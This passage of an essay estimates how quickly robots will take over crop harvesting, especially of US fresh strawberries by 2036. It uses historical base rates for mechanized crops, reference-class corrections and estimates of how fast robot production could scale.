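Economists did best when they predicted what growers would buy. Zepp's method and Calvin and Martin's both started from the growers' costs and alternatives. Huffman tried to predict when inventors would finish, and his error was about as large as theirs. Sellers' accuracy also depended on the machine. Deets already had customers, while Brown and Abundant Robotics were promising to finish a prototype, as John Rust's company had when it promised 500 cotton pickers for 1937. Whether growers were already using the machine seems to have mattered more than the forecaster's job, though a dozen cases are too few to separate the two.

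Prototype makers probably misjudge the last stage of development because each season reveals new problems. John Payne, who promoted farm robots on his blog, was too optimistic about farm robots in general, even though he did not design machines and so had no product to sell. In *An idea the time for which is growing closer* (Payne 2008), he wrote that he had expected robots to be doing most field work by then, or at least to be well on the way. He thought he had, if anything, underestimated progress in computing but "probably overestimated the rate of progress in robotics".

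### How far to trust the scores

These twelve cases are not a random sample. Failed predictions may be easier to find, because people look up old promises when they write about a machine that hasn't arrived, but pay little attention to promises that came true. The sample also leaves out some failures, because many startups closed without leaving a dated promise to check.

Goals also differ from forecasts. Western Growers may have chosen 50 percent to attract startups and investors, and could consider 20 percent a success. The same caution applies to Deere's announcement to investors, although its finance chief called it a commitment. Calvin and Martin's forecasts have a different weakness. They were harder to prove wrong because they gave no deadline and depended on rising wages.

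The column on the state of each machine also involves judgment. The table counts orange shakers as in use because Florida's growers were harvesting with them in 2000. But the shakers could not handle late Valencias without a spray that regulators had not approved. If the shakers count as unfinished, the engineers' forecast becomes another failed forecast about an unfinished machine, and the pattern looks stronger.

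## How can the record be turned into a forecast?

A base rate for harvest machines has to include the crops for which no machine worked. The sixteen crops in San's patent study are a reasonable sample because San chose them for their heavy use of foreign labor in 1964 (at least 4,000 person-months each), not for what happened to them later. But Barnett and colleagues studied crops whose growers were already using a machine, which may be why their 1978 projections of lost jobs look too high.

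### What happened to sixteen crops

The table shows whether people or machines harvested most of each US crop by weight, including fresh and processed produce. Its main sources are Calvin and colleagues' case studies and a list of crops without a workable harvester, which Sarig, Thompson and Brown published through the Center for Immigration Studies in 2000.

| Crops | 1964 | 1975 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
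| Cotton, sugar beets, beans | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Potatoes, sugarcane | Probably machine | Machine | Machine |
| Tomatoes | Hand | Machine | Machine |
| Grapes | Hand | Hand | Machine |
| Cucumbers, tobacco | Hand | Hand | Unclear |
| Apples, asparagus, celery, citrus, lettuce, melons, strawberries | Hand | Hand | Hand |

Several entries are judgment calls. Machines already dug potatoes in 1964, but in some regions people still gathered them off the ground. Louisiana growers cut sugarcane by machine, while Florida growers used hand crews into the 1990s. Machines harvest many pickling cucumbers, but people pick the ones sold fresh. Some types of tobacco suit a machine, but crews still cut others by hand.

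In the mid-1970s, lettuce growers were still far from switching to machine harvesting, so Johnson and Zahara could only model the effect on jobs. They estimated that cutting a quarter of the iceberg harvest by machine would eliminate 7.8 percent of full-time jobs.

### Counting the years at risk

People still harvested eleven of the sixteen crops mostly by hand in 1964. Each of these crops adds one crop-year at risk for every year until machines take over most of its harvest, or until the present if they haven't.

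base rate = crops that switched ÷ crop-years at risk

Tomatoes add four crop-years, because machines were harvesting most of the national crop by about 1968. Grapes switched sometime after 1975. Growers were using only 103 grape harvesters in 1972, and machines now pick most wine grapes, which outweigh table grapes and raisins. The exact year is unknown, so a common convention is to use the middle of the interval, about 2000, which gives 36 crop-years. The other nine crops add 62 each, for a total of 558.

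That makes two switches in 598 crop-years, or about 0.33 percent a year. The chance that a given crop switches within ten years is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0033)^10 ≈ 3 percent

If cucumbers and tobacco also switched around 2000, the count is four switches in 546 crop-years, and the ten-year chance rises to 7 percent.

The nine crops other than tomatoes and grapes belong in the count because in each of their 62 years a machine could have taken over and did not. Counting only tomatoes and grapes gives an average wait of 20 years, which would have implied a strawberry harvester by 1984. Medical researchers likewise count patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. These patients have no date of death, but the years they survived lower the estimated death rate.

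Crops whose production moves abroad complicate the count. Imports now supply almost all the asparagus Americans eat, so a mechanical asparagus harvester has had little chance to succeed in the United States in recent years. But dropping asparagus from the count after 2010 removes only 16 crop-years and barely changes the rate.

The choice of crops matters more. If potatoes and sugarcane were still mostly hand-harvested in 1964, the higher count becomes six switches and the ten-year chance becomes about 10 percent. San also ran the patent analysis with ten more California crops. Prunes, almonds and walnuts probably switched after 1964, while people still pick the apricots, pears, fresh plums, lemons and sweet cherries by hand. Sources disagree about olives and canning peaches. Adding all ten crops to the original eleven gives a ten-year chance of 5 to 9 percent.

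These figures are much lower than the share of food that machines harvest. Choices (2012) repeats an estimate that in 2000 machines harvested 75 percent of US vegetables and melons and 55 percent of the fruit. A few very large crops account for much of that tonnage, and many of them were mechanized long ago. The share is therefore a poor guide to how often growers mechanize a crop that people still pick by hand.

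The rate also fell. From 1964 to 1975 there was one switch in 114 crop-years, or about 8 percent per decade. After 1975, counting only the switch in grapes, there was one in 484, or about 2 percent per decade. Labor was plentiful and public research money scarce for much of the later period, so today's rate could be higher than 2 percent. But the earlier rate is based on a single switch, in canning tomatoes.

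### Crops with a machine in 1964

Tomato growers could already buy a harvester when the Bracero program ended. Grape growers were close behind, since two Cornell University professors and two New York growers had developed a workable harvester in the early 1960s. The NBER Digest (2017), which summarizes economic research, similarly separates tomatoes, sugar beets and cotton from crops with no advanced machinery. Beets and cotton had already switched to machines by 1964, so of these crops only tomatoes and grapes were left to switch.

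| Group of crops | Switches | Crop-years at risk | Rate per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 2 to 4 | 598 to 546 | 0.3 to 0.7% | 3 to 7% |
| Tomatoes and grapes | 2 | 40 | 5% | 40% |
| The other nine | 0 to 2 | 558 to 506 | 0 to 0.4% | 0 to 4% |

The chance within ten years is at least ten times higher for the crops that already had a machine. The estimate for these crops is very rough because it comes from two cases, tomatoes, which took four years, and grapes, which took about 36.

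Switching may still be possible despite the zero in the bottom row. Under the statistical "rule of three," if an event has not happened in 558 independent tries, its true rate is probably below 3/558, or about 0.5 percent a year. That would still allow a 5 percent chance over ten years. The true uncertainty is larger because crop-years are not really independent, since the same immigration policy and research budgets affected all nine crops.

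Hindsight also makes it easier to tell which machines were ready. In February 1964, the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Mechanizing the Harvesting and Orchard Handling of Fruits* reported that one man with a machine could harvest as many blueberries as six hand pickers. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the blueberry harvest was ready for machines, but people still pick many of the blueberries sold fresh. *Labor-Intensive U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Industry Competes in a Global Market* (Calvin and Martin, 2010) noted that a workable system often needs advances in machines, plant varieties and farming practices, which may not arrive together.

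### A forecast for strawberries

Will robots pick at least half, by weight, of the strawberries that US farms sell fresh in 2036? A robot counts only if it finds and detaches the berries without a person guiding each pick.

Strawberries today fall between the groups in the table. Robots pick them in trials and some paid work, but none has clearly beaten a hand crew on cost over a whole season. A 5 percent chance within ten years, near the middle of the estimates for all the crops, is a fair starting point.

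The next step is to make an estimate from what is known about strawberry robots. For robots to pick half the crop by 2036, a company would probably have to be selling one by about 2031 that picks more cheaply than a crew. Growers would then have to adopt it about as quickly as tomato growers adopted their harvester. Someone impressed by recent progress might give such a robot a 60 percent chance and such fast adoption a 50 percent chance, for a combined estimate of 30 percent.

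Kahneman and Tversky's correction moves that estimate back toward the class average, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates have matched results. They designed it for quantities such as book sales, so it is only a rough guide for probabilities. Most past forecasts about unfinished harvesters missed, which argues for a low correlation. With ρ at 0.3:

5 + 0.3 × (30 − 5) = 12.5 percent

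A reasonable forecast is therefore about 12 percent, with a range from 3 to 27 percent. The low end uses the lowest count of past switches and ignores everything known about current robots. The high end sets ρ at 0.4 and starts from a 60 percent estimate, which someone who expects very capable general robots by 2030 might make.

Growers themselves have been too optimistic about harvest automation. In a study of apples, blueberries, strawberries, broccoli, lettuce and almonds, reported by Produce Blue Book, growers expected to automate about 20 percent of harvest work on average by 2025. Western Growers put the actual figure for that year at effectively zero.

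The forecast could also come true even as the US crop shrinks. Calvin and colleagues describe one future in which US strawberry acreage falls while shippers import more from Mexico. Robots might then pick half of a much smaller crop, just as machines' share of the raisin harvest rose while growers were pulling out vines. In another scenario, working robotic harvesters let California expand production and replace some imports.

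Half of the US fresh crop is about 430 million kilograms a year, based on 2017–19 production. Suppose a robot picks 30 kilograms an hour, the rate DailyRobotics claims, for 20 hours a day and 200 days a year, and loses a tenth of that time to breakdowns. It would pick 108,000 kilograms a year, so about 4,000 robots could pick half the crop, or perhaps 8,000 to cover the spring peak. At the 3.2 kilograms an hour that the German field robot managed, it would take more than 37,000 robots, even without allowing for the peak.

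Robots could be a commercial success while picking much less than half the crop. Picking a twentieth of it would take only 400 to 800 of the faster robots, and a 50% chance that robots will reach that share by 2036 seems reasonable.

### Reasons to expect robots sooner

Past harvesters needed a separate development program for each crop, which is hard to justify for a small crop. If a cantaloupe harvester cost the $50 million to $100 million that Western Growers estimates for development, and 70 machines could pick California's whole crop, the development cost would be $0.7 million to $1.4 million per machine. A general robot model that served ten crops of that size would cut this to a tenth if it cost the same to develop.

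The base-rate calculation treats each crop as independent, but robots that share one general model could learn to pick several crops at about the same time. Even if the chance for any one crop stayed low, many crops would be much more likely to switch together than the record suggests.

Research funding is also larger now. FarmWise alone raised more than six times what Florida's citrus department spent on its shakers between 1997 and 2005. FarmWise still closed, so money does not guarantee success. But hardly anyone funded this work in the 1980s and 1990s, which partly explains the long run of years without a switch.

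A robot that works all year also costs less per hour. If a robot costs $35,000 a year to own and works ten hours a day through a 60-day harvest, ownership costs $58 an hour. If it works 20 hours a day for 300 days, ownership costs about $6 an hour, though the robot would wear out faster. Some crops already allow year-round work. Lettuce crews and equipment move from Salinas to the San Joaquin Valley in November, to the Arizona border region from December to March, and back north in April. California also ships strawberries all year, though fewer in winter.

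The strawberry industry's structure could speed up adoption once a robot works. The four firms that market most of the fresh crop could lease robots to their growers, as some canners did with tomato harvesters. But they could also buy more strawberries from Mexico instead.

### Reasons to expect them later

The case for a general robot depends on skills transferring from one task to another, and nobody has yet shown that this works reliably across crops. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) blames a shortage of training data. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, or pieces of text, while the largest robot datasets hold about a million recorded tasks. Simulated practice is cheaper than recording real tasks, but it often leaves out the messiness of real places, so developers still need real recordings to check it against.

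Commercial robots have the same limits. In May, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off shelves in a pharmacy warehouse, at about 40 seconds a box. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The company has to train the robot on each new product, which it says takes five minutes. That would be a minor nuisance in a warehouse, but a strawberry field has no fixed list of objects to train on, because every berry hangs differently and the plants change through the season.

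Short seasons slow development. An apple robot that fails in October has to wait until the next autumn for another full trial, unless its developers can afford to follow the harvest to New Zealand. Developers get more chances to test on strawberries, so short seasons delay strawberry robots less than apple or cherry robots.

Growers can't always redesign their fields to suit a machine. A group of strawberry growers helped pay for two early prototypes. One needed the plants arranged differently, which made it uneconomical, and US growers did not adopt it.

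Growers also have alternatives to robots. Calvin and colleagues report that guest workers may pick up to half of the strawberries around Salinas and Watsonville. Calvin and Martin thought in 2010 that strawberry growers were better able than most to pass higher wages on to shoppers, because they faced little competition from imported fresh berries. Imports have since grown, but any cost that growers can pass on gives them less reason to buy a robot.

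Automation could also slow itself if, as San suggests, people who lose other jobs to AI compete for manual work and hold down wages. San expects this to limit both AI's long-run growth and the unemployment it causes.

A 10 percent fall in wages would cut $1,250 a week from the cost of the strawberry crew that cost about $12,500 a week without a conveyor belt, so the most a robot could cost and still compete would fall by the same amount. Wages could fall much less than that, since few Americans took farm jobs when the Braceros left.

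### How fast could factories build robots?

Even a very good robot would need factories to build it in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that human engineers and workers would run the factories, with little help from robots or superintelligent AI.

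Denain and Rivière also used reference classes. They looked at how fast output grew before and after six sudden jumps in demand. US fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year after it, so the annual multiple rose by a factor of about 2.2. For artillery shells in the United States and Europe during the war in Ukraine, the factor was 1.7. They settled on 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they considered most comparable. All six cases together range from about 1.2, for small drones during the war in Ukraine, to 4.65, for American synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing.

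They then checked those growth rates against how fast factories can be built and how many parts are available. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If humanoid makers bought the entire current supply, they could build at most about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025.

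The table gives their estimates if the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027. They gave no estimate for robotic arms. For wheeled robots they gave only a rough range of 150 to 600 million a year, shared with drones and based on the reference classes alone.

| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
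| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The reference classes alone suggested 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by then, so looking at factories and parts lowered the estimate. Denain and Rivière are also cautious about the recent doubling time for humanoids, because production started from a tiny base and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

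Their reference class has the same weakness as a list of successful farm machines, because in all six cases the product worked, or soon did, and a government wanted it urgently. That suits their question, which assumes a capable robot exists, but we can't use the growth rates to predict when such a robot will arrive.

Manufacturing capacity is unlikely to limit farm robots in particular. Even 8,000 strawberry-picking robots with two arms each would need only 16,000 arms, less than 3 percent of the robot arms made in 2025. A farm robot doesn't need legs or a humanoid's many joints. Cotton and tomato growers also waited far longer for a working machine than for factories to make enough of them.

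### Forecasts of general-purpose robots

Most of the 2026 forecasts for general-purpose robots are less precise than the one for strawberries. Understanding AI expects the remaining problems to take many years, perhaps decades, to solve. Besides transfer, these include handling objects, completing jobs that last for hours, and working reliably. In July, for example, a widely used humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree could work for only 5 to 15 minutes before stopping for 10 to let its motors cool.

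The newsletter compares today's robots with self-driving cars in 2015. In 2016, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. A decade later, the robotaxi company Waymo operates in 11 cities, and nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. In 2024 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that a new technology rarely goes from a laboratory demonstration to a working robot in less than ten years. By that rule, a method that first worked in 2025 would reach customers around 2035.

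Self-driving cars are a useful second reference class because, like the robots now in development, they rely on learned software. But driving errors can kill people, so robots that do low-risk work, such as picking berries, could spread faster than robotaxis have.

Companies are more optimistic, and several say they will put robots into homes by the end of 2026. One of them, 1X, will exclude families with young children from its first tests, and Understanding AI predicts that some of these robots will rely on remote human operators. A robot steered by a person in another building has not automated the work, so anyone scoring these promises should check whether a person is controlling the robot.

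The Stanford review predicts, without giving dates, that humanoids will take on simple industrial jobs first and work in homes and elder care later, because those settings require more dexterity and safety. It notes that humanoids sold for average prices as high as $200,000 in 2024, and that other kinds of robot can do many of the same jobs better. Denain and Rivière's report accompanied a set of robotics questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, and those questions should eventually provide predictions that are easier to score.

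### Which forecasts farm history can inform

Farm history is most useful for forecasting the use of robots in jobs that employers now pay people to do by hand, such as weeding, packing boxes or washing hotel sheets. An employer considering a robot for one of these jobs faces much the same decision as a grower considering a machine. The robot has to cost less than the workers it replaces, including the cost of its mistakes and of changes to the workplace, and the employer may be able to hire cheaper workers or move the work abroad instead.

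The farm record is less useful for forecasting robots that do household chores. Most families do not pay anybody to wash the dishes, so a robot would not save them wages. They may buy one for the free time or because they enjoy owning it, whereas growers bought tomato harvesters to cut labor costs. The spread of washing machines and dishwashers is probably a better guide to the household market.

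Farm history provides very little evidence about what a laboratory robot will be able to do next year. Better software can improve a learning robot without any change to its body, while improving older harvesters usually required new parts or new crop varieties. Physical Intelligence's robots completed ten of Benjie Holson's fifteen tasks within three and a half months, whereas Jack Hanna spent about two decades breeding a tomato that machines could harvest.

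A forecaster can use robotics research to estimate when a robot will be able to do a job, and farm history to estimate how long employers will take to adopt it. Once a harvester was on sale, machines took over most of the harvest in about two years for California's sugar beets, seven for canning tomatoes and 19 for cotton. If a robot that can match a strawberry crew goes on sale in 2031 and adoption takes between two and 19 years, robots would take over most of the harvest between about 2033 and 2050.
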